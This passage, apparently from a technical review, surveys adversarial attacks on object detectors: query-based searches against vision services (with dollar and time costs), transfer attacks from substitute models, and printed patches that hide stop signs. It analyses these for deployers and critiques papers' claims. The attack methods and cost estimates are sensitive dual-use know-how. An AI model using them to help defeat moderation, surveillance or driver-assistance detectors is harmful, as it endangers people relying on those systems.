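On a detector called GFL, the starting perturbation alone accounts for about two thirds of GARSDC's improvement over PRFA, so the genetic algorithm is responsible for only part of it. PRFA reached an mAP of 0.31 and the full GARSDC reached 0.16. Changing PRFA's objective to the joint aim brought its mAP to 0.27, while giving it a starting perturbation from one substitute brought it to 0.21. On YOLOX, a starting perturbation from one substitute left mAP at 0.31, and mAP fell to 0.23 only when the attack started from both substitutes. The second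 substitute also cut the queries on GFL from 3,037 to 1,838.

GARSDC is therefore best understood as a transfer attack that is then corrected over many queries. The less the attacker's substitute models resemble the target, the more queries it is likely to need, up to roughly as many as PRFA.

### The pixels a detection depends on

PRFA searches near the objects because white-box perturbations tend to be there. BlackCAtt, the method introduced in *Out-of-the-box* (Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler, 2025), instead uses queries to find which pixels a particular detection depends on, and then changes only those.

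Navaratnarajah and colleagues look for pixels they call causal, which form a minimal sufficient set. Suppose a detector reports a cat. A set of pixels is sufficient if the detector still reports the cat when the attacker blanks out everything else, and minimal if no smaller part of it is sufficient. To find one, a tool called ReX covers different parts of the image, queries the detector each time, and ranks the pixels by how much the detection seems to depend on them. It then uses the ranking to extract a sufficient set.

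Many causal pixels lie outside the object's box. At least some were outside it for 62 per cent of detections by YOLOv11 and 63 per cent by RT-DETR, a fast transformer-based detector. An attacker can sometimes make a detector miss an object without altering the object itself. In one example, a slight blur outside the box removed the detection of a cake, although its score was only 0.27 to begin with. A single blur, shift or burst of noise removed YOLOv11's detection in 7.8 per cent of attempts when applied to causal pixels inside the box and 3.3 per cent when applied to those outside.

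The basic form of BlackCAtt needs only the detector's boxes and labels. The attacker adds noise to the causal pixels outside the box, then to those inside, then to all of them, and checks after each query whether the detection has disappeared, its label has changed or a false detection has appeared nearby. One variant places 3 to 15 soft-edged spots of noise on the highest-ranked pixels. Once an attack succeeds, the attacker gradually weakens the noise and keeps the weakest version that still works.

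With a limit on visible change, the attack variants removed YOLOv11's detection in 28 to 33 per cent of attempts, changed its label in 17 to 22 per cent and added a false object in 48 to 53 per cent. Noise placed along the edge of the box had these effects in 10, 4 and 23 per cent of attempts. The variants did well for a search that uses only labels, but they were compared with crude noise and not with another search of that kind.

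The figure in Navaratnarajah and colleagues' abstract comes from a different setting, in which the attacker also has scores and a loss function, which may be more than an ordinary interface returns. When they restricted Square Attack to the causal pixels, the share of the image that was changed fell from 0.987 to 0.072, and the success rate for removing an object from YOLOv11's output fell from 27.7 to 24.0 per cent.

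The concentrated version changes fewer pixels but changes each one more. Both versions have the same limit on the root-mean-square change, 4/255, so an attacker who uses all of it on 7 per cent of the pixels changes each of them by about 15/255 instead of 4/255. The concentrated version still scored better on a learned measure of visible difference, so it is probably harder to see.

Finding the causal pixels also takes far more queries, about 2,125 per image, compared with an average of 274 for a successful removal with plain Square Attack. Navaratnarajah and colleagues point out that the attacker can reuse the pixels for other attacks on the same image, but this doesn't help an attacker who has only one goal.

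The average of 274 is itself misleading. The cap was 3,500 queries, and nearly three quarters of the attempts failed. If the failures were in the average, it would be above 2,500, so it must cover successes only. An attacker who runs every attempt to the cap would spend about 9,400 queries for each success:

$$\frac{0.723}{0.277}\times 3{,}500+274\approx 9{,}400$$

Giving up earlier on stubborn images would bring this down considerably.

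### Transformer detectors and crowded pictures

The same experiments are some of the best evidence on transformer-based detectors. The table shows how often plain Square Attack succeeded, in per cent:

| Detector and images | Object removed | Label changed | False object added |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv11, one detection | 27.7 | 5.4 | 79.2 |
| RT-DETR, one detection | 8.1 | 2.5 | 93.9 |
| YOLOv11, several detections | 4.4 | 0.6 | 17.3 |

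RT-DETR is much harder to fool into missing objects than YOLOv11, but it can be made to detect nonexistent ones after only 19 queries on average. Sparse-RS, another random search, may change only 0.5 per cent of the pixels, but by any amount. It also hid objects from YOLOv11 more often, succeeding in 76.9 per cent of attempts, compared with 18.0 per cent on RT-DETR.

RT-DETR's objects are hard to remove, but it would be rash to credit its transformer design. Navaratnarajah and colleagues compared it with the smallest YOLOv11 model, which was less confident before any attack. Only 24 per cent of that model's detections scored above 0.91, compared with 84 per cent for RT-DETR. An attack must lower a score of 0.95 by more than it would a weaker one, whatever the detector's design. RT-DETR also doesn't use non-maximum suppression, so the usual problem of replacement boxes can't explain the difficulty.

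Other results support this but do not settle it. In *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026) use queries to design patches. They report "strong suppression" on convolutional detectors and "substantial suppression" on the transformer-based YOLOS.

The last row of the table may matter more to deployers. Navaratnarajah and colleagues write in their main text that a small test on images with several detections gave similar results, but in the detailed figures removal falls from 27.7 to 4.4 per cent. If success there requires every box to disappear, some of that fall follows from the definition. The fall in false objects, from 79.2 to 17.3 per cent, is harder to explain, since adding one false box should be no harder when the image already contains several objects. Street and warehouse cameras mostly record scenes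 with several objects, so the single-object figures probably overstate how well the attack would work on them.

### When the answer says very little

Fabricating objects on a clean image by random search is difficult because the interface omits every candidate below the score threshold. *Steal Now and Attack Later* (Chen et al.) therefore starts its attack from a grid of pasted objects.

The attacker first creates a version of the image without applying the perturbation budget. One query shows which cells of the grid contain a reported object, and the attacker adds objects to cells that have too few before the next query. Every query tests the whole grid, so this method uses queries more efficiently than changing one place at a time. The attacker then tightens the limit on colour changes in stages. If too many objects disappear at one stage, the attacker goes back to the previous version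 and tries again with different random changes.

Almost all of the preparation can be done without access to the target. About 500 photographs supply enough objects, and it makes little difference which detector picks them out. The attack on Faster R-CNN succeeded on 31 per cent of images at the largest budget when YOLOv8 picked out the objects, and on 35 per cent when Faster R-CNN did.

The grid works less well on DETR, where success reached only 28 to 29 per cent. Chen and colleagues suggest that attention, the mechanism by which a transformer relates distant parts of an image, lets an object in one cell affect the others, so the attacker can't improve the cells independently.

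Google's cloud vision service brought further complications. It seemed to slow transfers when requests were frequent, and it rejected some images outright. A false "2D barcode" detection sometimes suppressed detections of other objects far from it. Services also resize images to undisclosed dimensions. If a service shrinks images a lot, several of the attacker's proposed images may become identical, and the attacker pays for queries that reveal nothing.

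### What the queries cost

Chen and colleagues put the average cost of an attack at less than one dollar. At the price they quote for Google's service, $1.50 per 1,000 requests, one dollar pays for fewer than 670 queries. Their estimate is therefore more consistent with the 500 requests needed to collect objects than with an attack capped at 4,000 queries, which would cost up to $6.

In September 2025, Google Cloud listed object localisation, its object detection product, at $2.25 per 1,000 images after a free monthly allowance, and at $1.50 for the largest customers. The table applies the $2.25 rate to the query counts above and ignores the free allowance. Its times assume that the attacker waits for each answer before sending the next image, as random search requires. Chen and colleagues found that a request to Google took at most 10 seconds. The one-second figure assumes a faster connection.

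| Task | Queries | Price | At 1 second each | At 10 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One successful removal with Square Attack, YOLOv11 | 274 | $0.62 | 5 minutes | 46 minutes |
| Finding the causal pixels of one image | 2,125 | $4.78 | 35 minutes | 6 hours |
| GARSDC, average over six detectors | 2,538 | $5.71 | 42 minutes | 7 hours |
| PRFA, Faster R-CNN | 3,331 | $7.49 | 56 minutes | 9 hours |
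| *Steal Now and Attack Later*, full run | 4,000 | $9.00 | 67 minutes | 11 hours |
| One removal with Square Attack, failures included | 9,400 | $21.15 | 2.6 hours | 26 hours |

Only *Steal Now and Attack Later* attacked Google's service, so the other counts might be quite different there. Its attack succeeded on 15 to 18 per cent of images at the largest budget, so an attacker needs about six attempts for each success, at a total cost of no more than about $60. Working on many images at once can bring the first success sooner, but it doesn't reduce the cost.

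The money and time required would not deter someone with a serious motive. However, a run of 3,331 nearly identical pictures from one customer is unusual, and a deployer who looks for such patterns has a fair chance of spotting it.

### Compression, automatic checks and human eyes

An image that fools the model during the search may fail afterwards, because software compresses it or because somebody notices the noise. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Politecnico di Milano, measured both problems, along with automatic detection. The study tested an image classifier and no object detector, so its evidence here is only indirect, but it is still useful because it includes Square Attack.

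Panebianco and colleagues compared their attack, ECLIPSE, with three existing ones. Each attack tried to make a classifier that returned confidence scores label pictures of cats as dogs. Among the existing attacks, SimBA builds up a perturbation by changing pixels in small fixed steps, and SimBA-DCT does the same with the image's frequencies. ECLIPSE estimates how individual colour values affect the "dog" score, then blurs the estimates so that neighbouring pixels change together. It also uses a substitute model to choose which parts of the image to work on.

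They made 150 images with each attack for the compression and detection tests, and asked 127 people to rate how altered various pictures looked:

| Attack | Lost under 0.3 confidence after JPEG | Lost under 0.05 | Automatic detection (AUC) | Rated unaltered or slightly altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE | 89% | 18.7% | 0.50 | 63% |
| Square Attack | 27% | 15.3% | 0.96 | 9% |
| SimBA | 4% | 2.0% | 0.63 | 27% |
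| SimBA-DCT | 5% | 1.3% | 0.73 | 82% |

The paper's conclusion presents the 89 per cent as "adversarial success" after compression, which is too generous. ECLIPSE stops as soon as the "dog" score passes 0.5, so an image that stops at 0.52 and loses 0.29 in compression ends up at 0.23, and the classifier may well label it a cat again. Panebianco and colleagues' stricter measure, "surviving", counts images that lost less than 0.05. By that measure, ECLIPSE is only slightly ahead of Square Attack, and more than four fifths of the images from each attack failed.

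JPEG compression is less of an obstacle if it also applies to the queries. Panebianco and colleagues compressed the images after the attack had finished. If a service compresses every upload before running its model on it, the attacker's queries are compressed too, and random search will keep only changes that still work after compression. Compression weakens the attack most when the final image is processed differently from the queries, for example by a messaging app that compresses it again.

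The automatic check was a small classifier that looked for traces of an attack in an image's frequencies. AUC measures how well it separated attacked images from clean ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifier caught Square Attack almost every time, probably because squares with sharp edges leave a distinctive trace. PRFA's rectangles also have sharp edges and might be just as easy to catch, but the study did not test this. ECLIPSE escaped the check completely but needed a median of 8,125 queries, which would cost about $18 at Google's price.

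The survey is evidence against claims that query attacks are invisible. Its images had a perturbation budget of 0.05, the same as in the PRFA and GARSDC experiments, and more than half of the responses to Square Attack images were "very much visible", the highest rating. The respondents knew to look for alterations, and a bored operator watching twenty screens would notice less. Even so, a person who looks at the image may well notice an attack that uses this budget.

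### Which deployments are within reach

Query-based attacks suit services that accept image files and return detections to the sender. These include public vision services. They also include systems that check uploaded photographs, such as those that screen marketplace listings for banned goods, if they tell the user what they found. The attacker can work on a single file for as long as necessary and then submit the version that succeeded. Scores make this much easier, but BlackCAtt and *Steal Now and Attack Later* show that boxes and labels can be enough for some goals.

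If the only response to an upload is a notice that a moderator will review the picture, the attacker learns almost nothing from each attempt. A limit of a few dozen uploads a day would also rule out most of the attacks described here, unless the attacker has many accounts or a good substitute model to start from.

A live camera is much harder to attack this way. At 30 frames a second, PRFA's 3,331 queries would take nearly two minutes, even if the attacker could alter every frame and read every output. Cars and pedestrians would have moved long before then, and the perturbation fits only the image it was made for.

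An attacker who buys the same camera or driver-assistance system can query it without anyone limiting or monitoring the queries. But the attack still has to work on a scene that the attacker has not photographed in advance, so a perturbation made for one image is of little use. The attacker would need a pattern that works across many views, which takes more queries and usually a visible patch.

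## Attacks built on a substitute model

An attacker usually can't see the output of a detector connected to someone else's camera, so the only option is to develop the attack on a substitute model and transfer it to the target. This requires no queries to the target, so the deployer never sees the run of nearly identical images that querying would produce. However, the attacker can't tell in advance whether the target will make the same mistake as the substitute.

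### Why an error carries over

Suppose g is the target's gradient and h is the substitute's, each with one entry for every colour value in the image. The simplest gradient attack moves every colour value by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the substitute's loss, so δᵢ = ε·sign(hᵢ). For a small ε, the target's loss then rises by about

$$\sum_i g_i\,\delta_i=\epsilon\sum_i g_i\,\mathrm{sign}(h_i)=(2p-1)\,\epsilon\sum_i |g_i|$$

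Here p measures how far the two models agree, as the share of the target's gradient, by size, that lies on colour values where both gradients point the same way. A white-box attacker has p = 1 and gets the full gain. If the models are unrelated, p is about 0.5 and the perturbation does no more than random noise. At p = 0.6, the transfer attack gets a fifth of the white-box gain, which can be enough because white-box attacks are often stronger than they need to be. Real attacks take many steps, so the formula is only a rough guide, but it shows why transfer depends on the pair of models and not on the target alone.

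*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) provides the best-controlled evidence on what makes an attack transfer from one model to another. Its "detectors" are classifiers that label a face image as real or fake and draw no boxes. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira trained 60 of them, one for each combination of six backbones, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training images. They then computed perturbations of at most 8/255 for 2,000 fake images on each model and tested them on the other 59. The table shows how many percentage points a shared property added to the success rate when the other properties were held fixed.

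| Property shared by substitute and target | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training images | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad family only (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

AutoAttack is a standard bundle of attacks. CW-EOT optimises the perturbation over many slightly rotated, shifted, rescaled and noisy copies of the image. Mamede and colleagues suggest that models with the same backbone react to similar small changes, and that models trained on the same data learn the same unreliable cues. They did not compare the models' gradients, so this is only a plausible explanation.

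Pretraining matters in practice because developers commonly start from published weights, which an attacker can download without knowing anything else about the deployer. A substitute that only belongs to the same broad family as the target helps much less, which matters when interpreting reports that attacks do not transfer from convolutional networks to transformers.

The backbone has a similar effect in detectors. In a 2025 conference paper, *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors*, Phuc, Vuong and colleagues computed perturbations on Faster R-CNN. These cut the mAP of RetinaNet, which uses the same ResNet-50 backbone, from 22.9 to 0.6 per cent. The mAP of a detector based on the Swin transformer fell less, from 32.5 to 12.7 per cent.

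### Making a perturbation less specific

A perturbation optimised for long enough on one model begins to depend on that model's peculiarities, and much of the research on transfer aims to prevent this. In the benchmark *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) computed perturbations on ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255 and tested them on a Swin transformer. Plain repeated gradient steps fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6 per cent of images but Swin on only 15.7 per cent. Carrying over part of the direction from earlier steps raised the Swin figure to 28.1 per cent. Also using the gradients at neighbouring images raised it to 53.5 per cent, and a method called GRA reached 70.9 per cent. The substitute, target and budget were the same each time, so a low transfer rate may only be the result of a weak attack.

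Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion (OSFD) targets a detector's features, the patterns that the network extracts from the image before it predicts any boxes. An ordinary attack raises the loss at the detector's output, but the output stage differs considerably between detectors such as Faster R-CNN and DETR, while their features are more likely to be similar. According to Winter and colleagues, OSFD suppresses the features that matter most for the objects and amplifies those nearby, which produces false detections. Like CW-EOT, it also varies the image during the computation. It needs only one substitute model, and any kind of detection error counts as success.

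The attacker can also use several substitutes at once. Nguyen and colleagues give the general form:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_{m=1}^{M}\alpha_m\,L_{adv}(x+\delta,\,y;\,\Theta_m),\qquad \sum_{m=1}^{M}\alpha_m=1$$

Θₘ stands for the weights of substitute m, αₘ for its importance in the sum, and L_adv for a loss that is low when the attack works. A change that fools only one substitute lowers only one term, so the search favours changes that fool them all.

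The Context-Aware Transfer Attack (CAA) combines such an ensemble with the "helper" objects described earlier. It begins by changing only the victim's label. If that fails, it also relabels helper objects, adding one with each further attempt. This form of the attack takes a handful of queries, because the attacker has to check after each attempt whether it worked.

The ensemble attack by Cai, Tan and Asif, which later papers call EBAD, counts as grey-box because it reads the target's loss to tune the weights α. For the same reason, Yahn, Tekin and colleagues go further in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* and list it among the attacks on the target itself.

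### One image and no feedback

*Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors* (Cai, Rane and colleagues, 2022) addresses a harder task than CAA. The attacker gets one attempt and no feedback, and the deployer checks whether the reported objects plausibly belong together. If an attack makes the detector report a crosswalk as a boat, the list "person, boat, stop sign" looks suspicious, so the attacker also makes the detector report the stop sign as water.

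The attacker prepares two tables. One records how often each pair of labels appears together in the training images. The other gives the probability, measured on the substitute, that the attack can change an object's label from one class to another. For each object other than the victim object, the attacker considers the labels that occur with the victim's false label and picks the one the attack is most likely to produce. The attacker then runs a gradient attack on the substitute to change all the labels at once.

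The plan can fail the check it is meant to pass, because the check requires every pair of labels to have appeared together, while the attacker compares each new label only with the victim's. People appear with both sheep and sofas, for instance, but sheep and sofas hardly ever appear together. Such failures seem rare in practice, since the attack passed the check and produced the false label on up to 93 per cent of images when the target was the substitute itself.

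The table gives the results with Faster R-CNN as the substitute and a budget of 10/255, on 500 photographs with two to six objects each. An attempt succeeds if the victim gets the chosen label and the full list passes the check. All figures are percentages.

| Attack | Faster R-CNN itself | RetinaNet | Libra R-CNN | FoveaBox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels for all objects | 30.4 | 13.8 | 15.6 | 17.8 |
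| Consistent labels, chosen at random | 65.2 | 21.0 | 23.8 | 24.2 |
| Consistent labels, easiest to produce | 70.6 | 23.2 | 27.4 | 28.2 |
| Step-by-step attack after five queries | 85.2 | 35.8 | 40.2 | 46.2 |

About a quarter of single attempts succeeded on a detector that the attacker had never accessed. This is a good result for an attack that must produce a chosen false label without feedback. Raising the perturbation budget to 30/255 increased the success rates to between 49 and 57 per cent, but 50/255 added only 2 to 4 percentage points more. At that stage, the direction of the change, not its size, appears to limit the attacker.

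The conditions favoured the attacker, though. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the attacker and defender shared a set of labels and a table of co-occurring objects. All their detectors were trained on COCO images, and none was a transformer. Many of the failures with random labels came from the context check, so the comparison with random labels is weak evidence about a deployer who does not check context.

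### Seven detectors under the same attacks

Winter and colleagues ran these attacks under the same conditions in the benchmark cited earlier. They tested seven COCO-trained detectors on the Pascal VOC 2007 test images. They chose recent attacks with public code, which excluded vanishing attacks because no recent one had public code. YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN served as substitutes, while FCOS, DETR, YOLOX and DINO (a later relative of DETR) served only as targets. They gave EBAD access to the loss of one of its own substitutes instead of the target's, then tested the finished image on the other detectors.

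The table shows the percentage of its original mAP that each detector lost. An asterisk marks a white-box result, where the attacker used that detector as a substitute.

| Detector and backbone | mAP before attack | CAA | EBAD | OSFD from YOLOv3 | OSFD from Faster R-CNN | OSFD from Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, Darknet-53 | 75.8 | 92.1* | 74.5* | 91.3* | 70.4 | 67.3 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 79.3 | 95.7* | 72.5* | 90.7 | 95.7* | 89.8 |
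| FCOS, ResNet-50 | 78.9 | 41.2 | 39.0 | 92.6 | 96.7 | 88.7 |
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 80.3 | 54.7 | 53.9 | 89.5 | 93.4 | 89.8 |
| Mask R-CNN, Swin-T | 86.9 | 15.8 | 17.1 | 85.5 | 77.6 | 99.4* |
| YOLOX, CSPNet | 87.5 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 84.3 | 70.2 | 76.1 |
| DINO, Swin-L | 89.6 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 27.3 | 15.4 | 40.2 |

(CAA and EBAD ran at a setting of 30, and the EBAD column is for the version that read YOLOv3's loss.)

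OSFD transferred far better than the others. Excluding DINO and the white-box results, it removed 67 to 97 per cent of mAP, compared with 11 to 55 per cent for CAA and EBAD. Its changes to the image were also less visible. It shifted no colour value by more than 7, and Winter and colleagues found changes like these hard to see, whereas CAA at this setting left visible artefacts. In a small check by Gu and colleagues, random noise of about that size hardly affected a detector, so lower image quality can't explain the damage.

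The attacks' different goals explain some of the gap. CAA and EBAD aim for a chosen false label, while OSFD aims for any error, and mAP counts every error. But CAA cut mAP by more than 90 per cent on its own substitute models and by only 11 per cent on YOLOX, so its perturbations also transfer poorly.

The backbones explain much of the pattern for CAA and EBAD. Both attacks used Faster R-CNN as a substitute, and both did the most damage to FCOS and DETR, which share its ResNet-50 backbone. The three detectors with other backbones lost at most 17 per cent. They also had the highest mAP before the attack, so the effect of a different backbone cannot be separated from that of a better detector in this benchmark.

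### Do these attacks fail on transformers?

Winter and colleagues conclude that modern attacks show "a significant lack of transferability to transformer-based architectures". Their own mAP figures don't support so broad a claim. DETR is a transformer-based detector, and OSFD removed 89 to 93 per cent of its mAP. Mask R-CNN, here with a Swin transformer as its backbone, lost 78 to 86 per cent to perturbations computed on purely convolutional detectors. Even CAA and EBAD did more damage to DETR than to YOLOX, which is convolutional. (Their separate table of finding and naming errors is no help with Mask R-CNN, because its row there repeats the FCOS row figure for figure.)

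The claim therefore depends on the results for DINO. It might hold if limited to detectors that are transformers throughout, since DETR has a convolutional backbone and Mask R-CNN has a convolutional design around its Swin backbone. But DINO is the only such detector in the benchmark, and it still lost 40.2 per cent of its mAP when the substitute also had a Swin backbone, though a smaller one. The paper's text gives DINO's largest loss as 27.3 per cent, which leaves out that result.

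DINO's size may explain its resistance at least as well as its design. In the experiments by Phuc and colleagues, the same perturbations from Faster R-CNN cut the mAP of the smallest YOLOv8 model by 85 per cent and that of the largest by 65 per cent, although both are convolutional and belong to the same family. A fair test would attack a small DINO and a large one, with similar training and the same substitute.

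DETR also scored much lower than a Swin-based detector in earlier transfer experiments that Yahn and colleagues quote. An attack called GHFD, computed on Faster R-CNN, left DETR with an mAP of 12.7 and the Swin detector with 42.3. If the scores before the attack were close to the 42.1 and 56.8 that Yahn and colleagues measured in their own tests, DETR lost about 70 per cent of its mAP and the Swin detector about 26 per cent.

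DINO is not robust to an attacker with full access. Yahn and colleagues' AFOG attack cut the mAP of DINO with the Swin-L backbone from 56.8 to 7.3 on COCO, with a budget of 8/255 and only ten steps. A variant designed to make objects vanish cut it to 2.4. DINO resists perturbations computed on other models, perhaps largely because few attackers have used a model like it as a substitute. Winter and colleagues point out that most published attack code depends on older software that doesn't include such detectors. If that is the reason, DINO's advantage could shrink as soon as someone updates the code.

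### The same model with different weights

An attacker who knows that the target is a YOLOv3 may still choose a poor substitute, because attacks can transfer badly between implementations of the same model. TOG is a set of older white-box attacks that follow the gradient of the detector's loss, with versions for vanishing, fabrication, mislabelling and errors of any kind. As noted earlier, the version for errors of any kind reduced mAP to almost zero on the YOLOv3 in TOG's own code, but not on a YOLOv3 from a different software library. The other versions transferred even less. The vanishing attack, for example, cut mAP by 78 per cent on TOG's own YOLOv3 and by 12 per cent on the other.

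AFOG shows that a perturbation can lose its effect even when the model stays the same. The attack multiplies the perturbation at each pixel by a learned weight, which concentrates the change where the detector is most sensitive. Resizing the attacked image undid most of the damage to DETR, probably because the perturbation depended on an exact pattern of neighbouring pixels, which resizing averages away. The perturbation was not too faint to survive resizing, since the test allowed changes of up to 30/255, a generous limit.

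Despite these failures, adjusting a public model does not necessarily make a deployer safe. Winter and colleagues trained YOLOv3 further on ordinary, unattacked VOC images, as a deployer might with its own pictures. They then repeated the same set of attacks, apparently with images computed on the original model. Against EBAD at its weakest setting, the further training raised mAP from 22.0 to 48.7 per cent. Against OSFD, it raised mAP only from 6.6 to 8.3 per cent. An attacker with the public version of a model may therefore do nearly as well against a fine-tuned copy, if the attack works on features and not on the details of one output stage.

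### A claim of 98 per cent

Phuc and colleagues report a black-box success rate of "up to 98%", far above most figures for transfer attacks. This rate is the share of mAP that the target loses, not the share of images on which the attack works. The attacker repeatedly adds the gradient of the loss to the pixels inside the predicted boxes, and stops when the detector finds no objects or the image reaches a set level of distortion.

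The figure holds only for the VOC images. On COCO, the best substitute was YOLOv8x, the largest YOLOv8 model, and its perturbations removed between 74 per cent of mAP (from the Swin detector) and 94 per cent (from the smallest YOLOv8). These would still be strong results, but the two sets of images disagree in a way that is hard to explain:

| Substitute and target | mAP lost on COCO | mAP lost on VOC |
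|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN to YOLOv8x | 65% | 69% |
| YOLOv8n to YOLOv8x | 26% | 98% |

The models are the same in both columns, and all were trained on COCO. The choice of images hardly matters when Faster R-CNN is the substitute, but it turns a weak attack into an almost perfect one when the substitute is YOLOv8n, the smallest model in its family. On VOC, the perturbations computed on YOLOv8x left the other seven detectors with a lower mAP than YOLOv8x itself, although a perturbation normally does the most harm to the model it was made for.

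Much larger changes to the VOC images would explain both oddities. Readers cannot rule this out, because the paper gives no limit on how far any colour value may move. It measures distortion by how well the altered image correlates with the original, and uniform changes in brightness and contrast do not affect that correlation. Halving the contrast of the whole picture, for example, would give a measured distortion of zero.

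The same gap weakens the paper's finding that larger models make better substitutes. In its example of a bear, the attack on the smallest YOLOv8 distorted the image by 0.04 per cent and the attack on the largest by 5.6 per cent. The larger distortion might have transferred better whichever model produced it.

The detectors also discarded any detection with a confidence score below 0.50, which makes objects easier to hide. In one of the paper's examples, a detector with that threshold found nothing after 90 steps, while one with a threshold of 0.25 still detected objects, though inaccurately. The COCO results are reasonable evidence that perturbations can transfer strongly when the attacker may change the image a lot. The 98 per cent figure is not comparable with results obtained under a fixed budget.

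### What one substitute can miss

A low average success rate can understate the risk from an attacker who tries several substitute models. When Mamede and colleagues tested deepfake classifiers, AutoAttack succeeded in 7.2 per cent of attempts and CW-EOT in 19.5 per cent, averaged over all pairs of different models. But when they counted a fake image as a success if any perturbation from any other model got it past the target, the average rose to 96.4 per cent. It was still 64.5 per cent when they excluded every substitute that had the target's backbone or had been trained on all of the target's fake training images.

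These are upper bounds, as Mamede and colleagues say. Even under the stricter test, the attacker has 60 to 80 versions of each image, depending on the target, and only the best one counts. A real attacker would have to submit them one by one and learn which had worked. The stricter test also allows substitutes with the same pretraining as the target, and shared pretraining was the largest advantage under CW-EOT. The classifiers were not especially good at their task, so many of the fakes may have been close to the decision threshold before any attack.

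The warning still applies to detectors. Someone who tested DINO only with OSFD images from Faster R-CNN would have seen a loss of 15 per cent, although a different substitute caused a loss of 40 per cent. To find out how exposed a model is, a deployer should therefore test it with several substitutes, including one with the same backbone and pretraining as the model.

There is little evidence on current models. The newest YOLO version in these transfer experiments is YOLOv8, and none of them includes RT-DETR or YOLO26. Nguyen and colleagues also evaluate detectors with vision-language pretraining, which learn from images and text together, and they list stronger attacks on modern detectors as one of the gaps in the research. This lack of evidence matters little to an organisation that runs a published model unchanged, since an attacker can download the same model.

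Nearly all of these attacks also need the finished image before they can compute a perturbation. On the benchmark's graphics card, each image took 17 seconds with EBAD, 44 with OSFD and 84 with CAA, which is far too slow for live video. Phantom Sponges was the only attack in the benchmark to add the same perturbation to every image, and it reduced mAP by only 2 to 19 per cent. An attacker who can only stand in front of the camera has to physically put the pattern into the scene.

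## Printed patches and altered objects

An attacker who wears a printed pattern or covers a road sign with a poster doesn't need access to the image file, because the deployer's camera captures the pattern or poster. With a transfer attack, the attacker doesn't need the detector's outputs either.

In exchange, the attacker loses control over the picture. The printer shifts the pattern's colours, distance shrinks it, a slanted view squashes it, sunlight or shade changes its brightness, and the camera sharpens and compresses the result. A change of 8/255 would probably disappear among these distortions. Physical attackers therefore use adversarial patches, whose strong colours are more likely to survive.

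### One pattern for many views

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, set out an objective for hiding a stop sign, and later patch attacks use similar ones. In slightly simplified notation, the attacker looks for the pattern P that solves

$$\min_{P}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,t}\Big[\max_i\, s_i\big(A(x,P,t)\big)\Big]+\lambda_1\,\mathrm{TV}(P)+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{NPS}(P)$$

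Here x is a photograph, t is a randomly chosen viewing condition, and A(x, P, t) is the photograph with the pattern pasted in as it would look under that condition. The "stop sign" score for candidate box i is sᵢ. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the last two terms count.

Taking the maximum score addresses the replacement boxes described earlier, because the attacker lowers the highest score until another candidate box has a higher one, then lowers that box's score.

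The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over photographs and viewing conditions. Suppose one pattern cuts the sign's score to 0.02 from straight ahead but leaves it at 0.80 from nine other viewpoints, for an average of 0.72. Another pattern leaves the score at 0.20 from all ten viewpoints, which is below a threshold of 0.25. The search selects the second pattern because its average is lower. Researchers call this technique Expectation over Transformation. Eykholt and colleagues found that they needed it even to handle changes in position, because their early patterns stopped working when the sign moved to another part of the image.

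TV stands for total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P)=\sum_{i,j}|P_{i+1,j}-P_{i,j}|+|P_{i,j+1}-P_{i,j}|$$

Smooth patterns work from further away, as Eykholt and colleagues observed, because they survive when the camera merges neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with brightness 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while the smoother row 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1 has a total variation of 1. From twice as far away, the camera merges each pair of pixels into one. The first row becomes 0.5, 0.5 and loses its pattern, while the second becomes about 0.17, 0.83 and still runs from dark to light.

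The non-printability score (NPS) is the sum of the distances between each colour in the pattern and the nearest colour a printer can produce. Without it, the search might rely on a vivid green that would look duller when printed.

The search optimises the pattern only for the conditions it simulates. These terms don't make the pattern inconspicuous, so attackers who need that add another term or restrict where the pattern can go.

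### Altered stop signs in 2018

Eykholt and colleagues computed their patterns with white-box access to YOLOv2. They printed them as a poster that covered a whole stop sign and as a pair of stickers that covered two strips of it. They filmed each sign, starting 30 feet (9 metres) away and continuing until it left the picture, and ran the videos through Faster R-CNN to test whether the attacks transferred to it. The table shows the share of frames in which the detector reported no stop sign.

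| Printed test | YOLOv2 (white-box) | Faster R-CNN (transfer) |
|---|---|---|
| Poster, indoors | 85.6% | 85.9% |
| Stickers, indoors | 85.0% | 58.9% |
| Poster, outdoors | 72.5% | 40.2% |
| Stickers, outdoors | 63.5% | 18.9% |

Each figure comes from several seconds of video, or 209 to 249 frames. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so this is much weaker evidence than 200 separate trials would be. The Faster R-CNN software reported only objects that scored at least 0.80, so a sign that scored 0.75 counted as hidden. Eykholt and colleagues give no figures for an unaltered sign, so some of the apparent transfer may be due to that threshold.

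In an indoor white-box test, stickers on a wall and a cupboard made YOLOv2 report stop signs that were not there. It did so in 25 to 79 per cent of frames, depending on the video, when filmed from within 10 feet. The researchers call the test preliminary.

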